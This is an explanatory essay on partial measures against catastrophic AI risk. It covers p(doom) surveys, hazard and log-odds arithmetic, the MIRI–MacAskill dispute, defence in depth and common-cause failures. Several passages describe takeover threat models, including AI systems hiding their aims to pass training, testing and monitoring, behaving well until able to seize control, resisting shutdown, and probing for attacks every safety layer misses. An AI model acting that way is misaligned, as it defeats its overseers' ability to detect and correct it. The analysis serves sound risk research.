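# Partial Reductions of Catastrophic AI Risk and Cooperation Under Uncertainty

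## What it means to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe in part

An AI catastrophe is an outcome of AI development that kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future. Nobody has found a measure that would certainly prevent one. Most of what people and institutions can do is partial reduction, which lowers the probability of catastrophe without bringing it near zero. Examples include a test that catches some dangerous AI systems before release and a rule that keeps some would-be terrorists from getting an AI system's help. Judging such a measure requires some idea of how large the risk is without it and how that risk builds up over time.

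### What could happen, and who can change it

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts. One is misuse, in which people turn very capable AI into a weapon, for instance by having it help them make a pathogen. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, evades their oversight and resists shutdown. Developers cannot rule this out by reading the program. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, which nobody can adjust by hand to give the system a chosen goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about such systems for many years, and they judge that humanity could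 probably survive even an unprecedented disaster from misuse but could not undo a takeover by AI.

People can also lose control without any single disaster. Companies, governments and voters may hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, until people can no longer take those decisions back. One respondent to a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, described both this "gradual disempowerment" and a sudden "rogue AI" event, and thought either could end in extinction.

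Developers have the most direct influence on the risk. They choose what to train and when to release it. They can also restrict a system's access to files, code and the internet, or require a person to approve its actions. Governments can review models, license them or order them withdrawn. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the developer Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Researchers look for ways to understand and control AI systems, and funders decide how much of that work gets done.

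### How likely people think it is

People in the field often give their estimate as a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. These figures come from surveys and individual statements, and they rarely refer to the same event.

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with the researchers'. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records about the chance of large numbers of deaths by fixed dates. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures and introduces a dashboard on which AI models make such forecasts.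 *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports what those models predict.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic, drew wide attention in September 2026 with a post about the danger of human extinction. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure similar to Hubinger's and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

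| Who | When | Event | Period | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| 241 AI models | November 2026 | The same | No end date | Median 10% | Kauk |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030; by 2050 | 0.3%; 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
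| AI models on the institute's dashboard | Autumn 2026 | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2030; by 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% | Harford |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Undated | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | August 2026 | "P(doom)", not further defined | None given | 10–20% | Scribner |
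| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 or earlier | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None given | 10–25% | Scher and colleagues |

The most extreme views are further apart. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but warns of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

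Part of the spread comes from the wording. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a single panel's estimates depended heavily on the threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, about thirty times the figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The panel's larger event also differs from the one in the researchers' survey, because it includes a disaster that leaves most people alive and free but excludes a permanent loss of control that kills no one.

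The event and the period that an estimate covers also tend to change when other people repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", which would more than double the implied risk per year. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's estimate as one of human extinction, though the words that Scher and colleagues quote cover much more than extinction.

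The estimates also depend on how quickly AI advances. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the panel's median expert puts the chance of the mass-death event at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI instead matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Many of the panel's forecasters attributed the higher risk to faster progress leaving society less time to adapt.

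Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the researchers' survey, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the organisers had changed the question's wording and offered ranges to tick. People who work on AI risk professionally are self-selected in much the same way.

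### Why the estimates are judgments

No AI catastrophe has happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past cases the way an airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash can. Shendruk concludes that a p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. The 2023 survey also reports signs that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters. Hinton, whose own estimate appears in the table, told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

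The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested ordinary forecasts by having experts commit to a precise event and a deadline, then checking who was right. As Harford notes, this does not work well when the event is everybody's death. But people can score forecasts of smaller AI disasters, and a forecaster who does well on those has earned some trust on larger ones. It is hard to say how much, since a disaster that kills a thousand people may have different causes from one that ends human control.

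Agreement among forecasters would not settle the matter either. The middle 90% of the AI models that Kauk questioned gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers gave estimates between 0 and 70%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts, and Kauk thinks the models largely repeat an average of what humans have written. Their 10% estimate probably came from human estimates, so it adds little to them.

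Treating a poorly known risk as a small one would still be a mistake. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that extinction is near, makes this point in his essay *p(doom)* and passes on a suggestion from the researcher Aryeh Englander to start with the decision. If a government would act the same way at any probability between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, it does not need a more precise estimate. The published estimates are not precise enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 20% one, but they can still support a measure that seems justified at both.

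Such a figure is also difficult to use as a starting point because forecasters know that the odds depend on what people do. Some members of the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths could reach a tenth of humanity. Their estimates already include some of the benefit of those rules, so subtracting that benefit would count it twice.

### Absolute and relative reduction

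Suppose a measure lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. The absolute reduction is 2 percentage points. The relative reduction is a tenth, because 2 is a tenth of 20. If the risk started at 1%, the same relative reduction would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points.

Confusing a percentage-point reduction in risk with a proportional one can change an estimate by a large factor. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million people. If it meant a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

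Whether the relative or the absolute reduction is easier to estimate depends on the safety measure. An engineer may have reason to think that a safeguard stops one in ten of the failures that would otherwise end in catastrophe, without knowing how common such failures are. The relative reduction is then a tenth whatever the starting risk, but the absolute reduction is as uncertain as p(doom). It is 0.2 percentage points if the risk is 2%, and 2 points if the risk is 20%.

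### Hazard

The hazard shows when the danger arises, which a single probability of catastrophe does not. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant 1% a month, a world that has avoided catastrophe so far has a 99% chance of avoiding it for another month.

Over a year the monthly figures add up to 12%, but the probability of catastrophe is a little lower, since the danger in December threatens only a world that got through the months before. The exact calculation cuts the year into ever shorter intervals and multiplies the chances of surviving each. If H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the chance of survival is e^(−H), and so

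P = 1 − e^(−H).

With H = 0.12, P is 11.3%. The gap between H and P widens as H grows. Ten years at the same hazard give H = 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and P = 70%.

The formula also works backwards. Hubinger's 10% over ten years corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.09% a month. The panel's figures for rapid progress, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, look at first like equal amounts of danger before and after the middle of the century. Spread over the years, they imply a hazard of roughly 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and half that afterwards. (This is only approximate, as the figures are medians of separate answers.)

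H is convenient because a measure can lower it either by reducing the hazard or by shortening exposure to it. If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, halving it lowers H to 0.06 and the probability of catastrophe to 5.8%. Facing the full hazard for only six months has the same effect.

However, some of the danger does not depend on how much time passes. State hazard is the danger of having systems of a given capability in existence, and it grows with the time spent at that level. For example, while a model that can help to make a pathogen is available, each month brings another chance that someone will use it that way. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable level, and it depends on the number of moves and how dangerous each one is. When a developer trains a stronger system, the methods that kept its predecessor under control may fail on the new one. In an invented example,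 two years at a state hazard of 0.1% a month and three steps that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe give a total risk of 8.1%, most of it from the steps.

### The transition period

Many researchers expect AI to advance fastest once it can do AI research. The transition period runs from that point until the risk is low and stays low. It has no fixed length, and it may end badly or never end.

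The automation of AI research may be about to begin. In the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun human understanding and control. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when it would come, and those at universities doubted an explosive acceleration more than those at the companies did. The mathematician Klainerman is more sceptical still in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), accepting that AI systems already improve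 parts of their own training but expecting advances that require new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. If that is right, the steps in AI progress will be slower and further apart.

### Two positions

Scher and colleagues argue that the world should stop developing superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can proceed without catastrophic risk. They call this "the only acceptable solution". They want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, with verified limits on the computing power used for training, and they expect that it might have to last for decades. They consider alternatives such as licensing developers, strengthening defences early and building superintelligence in a joint international project inadequate, because nobody yet knows how to align such a system with human values. The strictest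 version of this position is that nothing short of a halt would change the outcome.

Others hold that many measures each help a little and that people should pursue all of them. Gowers attributes this view to Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the work. Tsimerman admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical theory, but thinks the situation calls for "all hands on deck". People on both sides can therefore want the same treaty but disagree about whether lesser measures are worth the effort.

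## How small improvements change the odds

People who want the same treaty can disagree about lesser measures because they have different ideas of how the chance of survival rises with effort. Every measure helps if the chance rises steadily, but a modest measure seems to make no difference if the chance stays near zero until the world has done a great deal.

### A threshold nobody knows

A town building a flood wall may not know how high the water will rise. The wall will either hold the flood back or fail, and one more row of bricks will probably make no difference. The row matters only if the water would rise above the old top but not the new one. The town still has a reason to add it, since nobody can tell in advance which row will keep the water out.

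Safety work on AI may be similar. Suppose that humanity survives if safety, measured in invented units, reaches a fixed but unknown threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. With 40 units, the chance of survival is 40%, and one more unit raises it to 41%. In 40 of 100 equally likely cases, the existing 40 units are already enough, and in 59, even 41 units fall short. The extra unit changes the outcome only in the one remaining case. Whoever contributes it almost certainly doesn't affect whether humanity survives, but still lowers the risk by one percentage point.

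In this example, a unit is worth one point whether the world has 5 units or 95, and a tenth of a unit is worth a tenth of a point. Even the smallest effort therefore counts, though whether people should give tiny chances their full weight is a separate question in decision theory.

This result depends largely on the even spread. The chance of survival at a given level of safety is the total probability that people assign to thresholds at or below that level. If they could rule out every threshold below 60, the first 60 units would add nothing by themselves, although later units would depend on them. So to conclude that small efforts are worthless, someone would have to be almost certain that the threshold lies beyond anything those efforts could reach, not just think that it is probably high.

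### The logistic curve and log odds

Most people would not spread their guesses evenly. They have a best guess for the threshold and consider values far from it less likely, which gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep around the best guess and nearly flat again at the top. A convenient curve of this kind is the logistic curve. If S is the probability of survival and x is the level of safety,

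S = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/w)).

Here m is the level at which survival is as likely as not, and w describes how widely the guesses spread around it. The odds of survival are S divided by 1 − S, the probability of catastrophe. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = (x − m)/w.

Each unit of safety therefore adds 1/w to the log odds, whatever the value of m. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree about how far away safety is but still agree on how much a piece of research contributes, as long as they accept the same w.

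Adding about 0.69 to the log odds, or one bit, doubles the odds. The change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| Survival before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Survival after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 2 to 199 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
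| 80% | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Someone who initially puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80% sees the risk fall from 20% to 11%, or by almost half. Someone who starts at 1% sees it fall from 99% to 98%. One person can therefore consider the result major and the other consider it negligible, even though they agree completely about the research.

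The logistic curve is convenient, but nobody has evidence that the true curve has that shape. With the evenly spread threshold, each unit adds the same number of percentage points to the probability. Going from 1 unit to 2 therefore doubles the odds, while going from 50 to 51 raises them by 4%. A pessimist who accepts this curve has no reason to think that effort is wasted when the odds are low.

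### Giving some credence to both positions

Suppose a reader who does not know whom to believe gives equal credence to two cases, one where humanity has a 50% chance of survival and one where it has a 1% chance. The overall chance is 25.5%. A measure that doubles the odds of survival in both cases raises the two figures to 66.7% and 2.0%, and their average to 34.3%. The reader's estimate rises by about 9 points, of which 8.3 come from the more hopeful case and 0.5 from the other. If the pessimists are right that the measure is useless in the 1% case, the gain shrinks by half a point.

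The averaging has to come last. Doubling the odds of the 25.5% average would give 40.6% and overstate the gain at 15 points, because the reader does not believe the actual odds are middling.

The hopeless case still matters. A halt to AI development might raise the chance of survival there from 1% to 90%, which would add 44.5 percentage points to the same reader's overall estimate. Giving the pessimists a 50% chance of being right is therefore a strong reason to seek a halt, but only a weak reason to neglect other measures, unless they make a halt less likely.

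### Yudkowsky's proposal and Karnofsky's reply

Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published an April Fool's Day post in 2022 that called survival "unattainable" and announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The goal was to gain dignity, which Yudkowsky measured by how much a person adds to the log odds of humanity's survival. By this measure, a project that doubles tiny odds of survival earns as much dignity as one that doubles even odds.

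*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains the goal of raising humanity's log odds of survival as a way out of a psychological trap. People who want humanity to survive but believe that nothing they do can make survival likely may change their beliefs and call it hope. Yudkowsky would have them change their goal instead, from survival itself, which either happens or doesn't, to raising its log odds, which anyone can try to do.

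The proposal also warns against planning as if an unwelcome fact were false because everyone would be doomed if it were true. One such assumption might be defensible, but a plan that relies on five, each with a 30% chance of being right, fits the real world about one time in 400. Yudkowsky expected any unforeseen good luck to help mainly those who had kept preparing for the world they believed they were in.

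Log odds are useful for comparing contributions, but they make a poor final goal. Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects. One doubles the odds of survival if the situation is almost hopeless, the other doubles them if the odds are even, and neither has any effect otherwise. If the funder shares the reader's equal credences, both projects have the same expected gain in log odds, but the first adds half a percentage point to the probability of survival and the second adds more than eight. Anyone who wants people to live should therefore convert log odds back into probability before choosing. Yudkowsky's conduct partly fits this, since he reported working hardest when he thought the odds were near 50%, where effort has more effect.

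Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later turned to AI risk, replied in 2023 that humanity was not stuck at the bottom of the curve. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align with fairly ordinary precautions, such as training some AI systems to find faults in others. Aligned systems could then outnumber misaligned ones, and might do much of the remaining safety research, fix weaknesses in computer security, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to regulate strictly.

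Karnofsky considered each of the main objections to this picture less than 50% likely to be right. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the chance that at least one of them is right can be higher. If three independent objections each have a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be enough to refute the picture, the chance that all three are wrong is 22%. That is still above the 10% he claimed, and far from the bottom of the curve.

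Karnofsky thought that humanity might be doomed despite excellent work or might survive despite terrible work. In the logistic formula, that much luck means a large w, which makes the curve less steep everywhere. At even odds, one unit of safety adds about 5 percentage points if w is 5 units but only half a point if w is 50. An effort made in the middle of the curve is therefore not futile, but it may not matter much.

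One of his reasons for hope has also weakened. He noted that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results, and he thought this gave them few chances to gain by deceiving their supervisors. He expected the situation to get worse, and developers now rely on such training far more.

### The case that partial measures fail

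In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt. MIRI's *The Problem*, which both of them reviewed, gives a shorter version of the case and puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The argument starts from how developers work. They release a system, see what goes wrong and correct it, which is possible only if people survive the failures. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have good reason to behave well until it could take control, so tests on systems that cannot take control reveal little about what one would do when it could. The first real test would come with the first system able to take control, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure. One company's caution also does not help if others carry on. MIRI holds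 that domestic oversight in the United States would not be enough, even if a few close allies copied it. Yudkowsky kept to this position in the April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and devoted another essay in May 2026 to the problem of having only one attempt.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, compares the situation to detecting a killer asteroid so late that there is only one chance to deflect it. Earlier experience with spacecraft would still help, so the essay calls today's alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant, which is a significant concession. The town building its wall is in the same situation, with a single attempt and an unknown requirement. Having no second chance means that people need more safety at the outset, but the next unit of safety still has value.

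MIRI's estimate of the risk isn't enough to make the case against partial measures either. It implies at most about a 10% chance of survival, and doubling the odds from there would add about 8 percentage points. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Doubling the odds would then add half a point, which is small compared with the danger but very large for what most safety projects cost. The case against partial measures therefore also depends on the claim that they barely improve the odds, even in relative terms.

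That claim depends on how much of what works on weaker systems also works on the first system able to take control. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between the two. If capability rises without such a break, researchers can use each generation of systems to make the next one safer. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of their book, treats this as its core disagreement with them and argues that most effort should go into opportunities to reduce risk that arise on the way to superintelligence.

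*Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that a weaker system's failed takeover attempt may teach people something but gives them no experience with a system that would succeed, and that even the smoothest progress eventually produces such a system. This is correct, and it shows that gradual progress cannot make the final step safe by itself. However, it doesn't establish how well earlier methods would work on a system that could take over. Researchers can measure how well their methods transfer from one generation of harmless systems to the next, but they cannot measure the last transfer in advance, so confidence in either direction goes beyond the evidence.

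In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, the main writer of *The Problem*, says slower progress improves humanity's chances the way driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. The comparison assumes that both drops are fatal, which is the point in dispute. If nobody knew whether the drop was 5 feet or 2,000, a driver who could not stop would have good reason to steer toward the lower edge.

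### MacAskill's case for many modest measures

The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Bensinger that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. MacAskill recommends many technical and political measures that each help a bit in expectation, including ways to slow a rapid acceleration of AI research. He says many of these measures are easy wins. He asks how anyone can be so sure that all this work is insufficient and that only a global moratorium would make a difference.

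A measure that cuts the risk of takeover from 70% to 65% is valuable, even though the remaining risk is appalling. A commenter in the same exchange replied that easy wins are not wins because they would not bring the risk below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%, but that is the wrong test for a partial reduction. A better objection is that MacAskill gives no figure for any of the easy wins. The general argument shows that modest measures can be valuable, but each one still needs evidence that it works.

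Measures can also interfere with each other, and both camps raise this concern. MacAskill fears that a campaign for a ban will draw people away from easier work, drive them to despair when no ban arrives, or concentrate control of AI so much that a few humans could seize power. He describes a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but dismissed the subject because they thought it meant stopping AI. MIRI sees its uncompromising message as a strength. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI, as a grantmaker, why it deserved money when better-connected groups were available, and being told "moral clarity". *Contra Collier on IABIED* adds that work on today's systems could do harm if it gave people false confidence.

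Suppose a reader gives the two cases equal credence, a halt would bring the chance of survival to 90% in both, and without a halt the lesser measure raises the average chance from 25.5% to 34.3%. If a halt has a 20% chance of happening, the measure is still worthwhile unless its interference cuts that chance to about 7% or less. If a halt has only a 5% chance, the measure is worthwhile even if it eliminates that chance. So someone who supports a halt and thinks it achievable has more reason to worry about distractions than MacAskill, who called the book's proposal extremely unlikely to happen.

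Some measures serve both aims. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", a system for tracking AI hardware and shutting down dangerous projects. It would also be useful for lesser accidents, which MIRI hopes will win it wider support than a ban. According to a summary of the book that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes with approval, the option to pause later is inadequate but a worthy first step. MacAskill also thinks the option to slow down would be extremely valuable. The two sides disagree about whether that would be enough, but this need not stop them from building it together.

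### Catastrophe by accumulation

The dispute between MIRI and MacAskill is about a takeover by very capable AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture of such a disaster the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a long series of lesser disruptions that wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions might come from misinformation, malicious use, loss of privacy or economic instability. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but dangerous in total.

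If catastrophe can happen this way, ordinary work on AI's present harms also reduces the extreme risk. Suppose society can withstand an unknown amount of damage, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units, and AI is on course to cause 10. The chance of collapse is then 50%, and preventing 2 of the 10 units lowers it to 40%. The benefit may be greater if the disruptions reinforce each other, as Kasirzadeh expects. For example, a public that has stopped trusting official information will cope worse with a cyberattack, so reducing misinformation also limits the harm from attacks.

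People can also watch this damage build up and make more than one attempt to repair it. Under the single-attempt argument, they could not do this with a superintelligence. Halting the development of more capable AI would do less to limit gradual damage, because existing systems could continue to cause it.

However, if a measure cuts the yearly damage by a fifth and society repairs nothing, the damage still reaches any given level, but takes a quarter longer. A lasting reduction in risk requires repair to keep pace with harm. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely the accumulative path is or where its critical threshold lies, so the hypothesis is a reason to expect value from gradual work but can't be used to estimate how much.

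### The effect of one career or one grant

People choosing a job or a grant have tried to quantify small reductions in risk. In 2023, a set of deliberately simple models introduced the "microdoom", a reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. A percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. The models assumed that 350 people worked on AI safety at the time and that the risk was above 20%.

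One model assumed diminishing returns. A workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no workforce, and the reduction would grow with the logarithm of the number of people. In a field of 350 people, one more career would then reduce the risk by 49 microdooms. The formula implies that the first 350 people had already removed 10 of the 20 points and that the other 99,650 would remove the rest. The result also depends heavily on the size of the field. If it had 3,500 people instead of 350, another career would reduce the risk by about 5 microdooms.

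A linear model assumed that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 percentage points of risk, with each added person removing an equal share, which gives 10 microdooms per career. Another model assumed that the existing 350 people had already removed 10 points, with a tenth of them responsible for nine tenths of the effect. This gives an average of 286 microdooms per person and a median of 31. These last two figures divide up credit for past work, so a newcomer can't use them to estimate what joining would change, especially if someone else would otherwise have done the same research.

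None of the three models includes a test of its curve against evidence, and the answer depends largely on the curve. In the table below, growth from 350 people to 10,000 always removes 10 points, as in the linear model, and only the path between those end points changes. On the accelerating curve, the benefit grows with the square of the number of people added, much as it would near the bottom of an S-shaped curve. The last column uses an assumed total cost of $5 million per career.

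| Assumed curve | First newcomer, in microdooms | Last newcomer, in microdooms | Newcomers needed for the first 0.01 point | Cost of the first 0.01 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 85 | 3 | 1.2 | $6 million |
| Straight line | 10 | 10 | 9.7 | $48 million |
| Accelerating | 0.001 | 21 | 305 | $1.5 billion |

The first newcomer is worth some 80,000 times as much on the logarithmic curve as on the accelerating one, although both curves reach the same total. On the accelerating curve, it makes little sense to judge a career by itself, because its value depends on whether hundreds of others will follow. For the same reason, a funder gets far more per person by paying for a large programme than for a single post.

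Funders have usually asked about the price of reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. In a discussion that began in 2021, one researcher who advised on such grants was comfortable paying about $100 million for that reduction if the evidence was solid, but leaned against paying $1 billion. A grantmaker's rough guess was $1 billion. Another participant derived a range of $34 million to $340 million from a guess about how grants for reducing existential risk compared with the best health charities, but warned that this was the wrong way to calculate it. Nobody had observed a grant lowering the risk by 0.01 points, and these figures were mostly opinions about what funders should be willing to pay, given their budgets and alternatives.

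A later calculation was an attempt to set limits on the price of reducing risk from first principles. If everyone who funds this work spent all their money and just managed to remove the whole risk, they would pay about $5.4 million per 0.01 point, so a project that costs less than this is excellent value. The upper limit, around $3 billion per 0.01 point, is the estimated cost of tens of millions of people working for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. For technical safety research, the median price was $27 million and the mean was about $94 billion. The mean is thousands of times larger because, in some of the simulated cases, research removed almost no risk for the money spent.

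The estimate for technical research included only the field's benefits. Its author acknowledged that the field might also have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and that people from the surrounding community had helped create several leading AI companies. If safety work has sometimes hastened the danger, some careers and grants have a negative number of microdooms, and we can't identify which ones by choosing a different curve.

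## Combining protections that can each fail

People make AI safer by adding particular protections, such as a training method, a monitor or a rule about who may use a model, and the value of each one depends on the others. A curve that plots survival against safety leaves this out because it treats safety as one quantity. Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted the same principle. Safety researchers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

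### Backups and chains

If protections fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their separate probabilities. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion. Dung and Mai compare this with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. That technique fails a tenth as often as any one layer, but a hundred million times as often as all ten together. If the ten layers always fail on the same occasions, though, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one layer.

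Other protections work only if several conditions all hold. A test for dangerous abilities prevents a disaster only if the test detects the danger, the developer acts on the result and no rival releases a similar system. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, all three hold 12.5% of the time. Raising the test's chance of detecting the danger to 60% adds 2.5 percentage points. If the other two conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the same improvement adds 8.1 points.

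With backups, the pattern is reversed. The table shows the effect of improving one protection from 50% to 60% in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | The other two each work 50% of the time | The other two each work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: all three must work | Success rises from 12.5% to 15% | Success rises from 40.5% to 48.6% |
| Backups: any one is enough | Risk falls from 12.5% to 10% | Risk falls from 0.5% to 0.4% |

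When other protections are weak, a backup is more valuable, but a protection that depends on them is less valuable. Someone who expects governments to ignore warnings therefore has good reason to fund safeguards that work without governments, and little reason to fund better warnings.

### Common-cause failure

Protections around the same AI system rarely fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one condition disables several at once. For example, a system that has learned to hide its aims may get through its developer's training, testing and monitoring. Similarly, a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's monitoring or access rules.

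Suppose three layers each fail independently 10% of the time, and a condition that arises 2% of the time disables all three. Without that condition, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. The total risk is therefore about 2.1% (2% plus 98% of 0.1%), almost all of it from the shared condition.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10% |
| Add a fourth layer of the same kind | 2.01% |
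| Add seven more layers of the same kind | 2.00% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate | 2.01% |
| Halve the shared cause | 1.10% |

Halving the probability of the shared cause lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, while adding any number of layers that the same cause disables lowers it by at most a tenth of a point.

Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the shared cause, which shows up only in joint failures. Each layer would fail 11.8% of the time, and an evaluator who multiplied the three figures would put the risk of all three failing at 0.16%, about a thirteenth of the true value. In fact, when one layer has failed, a second also fails 25% of the time, and when two have failed, the third fails 70% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to record which protections fail together. Even those records would not reveal a condition that will first arise in a more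 capable system.

An opponent can also defeat layers whose failures are independent. If three such layers each stop 90% of attempts, together they stop 99.9%, but someone who makes 1,000 separate attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A terrorist or a misaligned AI system may have a better chance than this by looking for attacks that every layer misses.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

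Dung and Mai asked how far the main techniques for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
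- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result.

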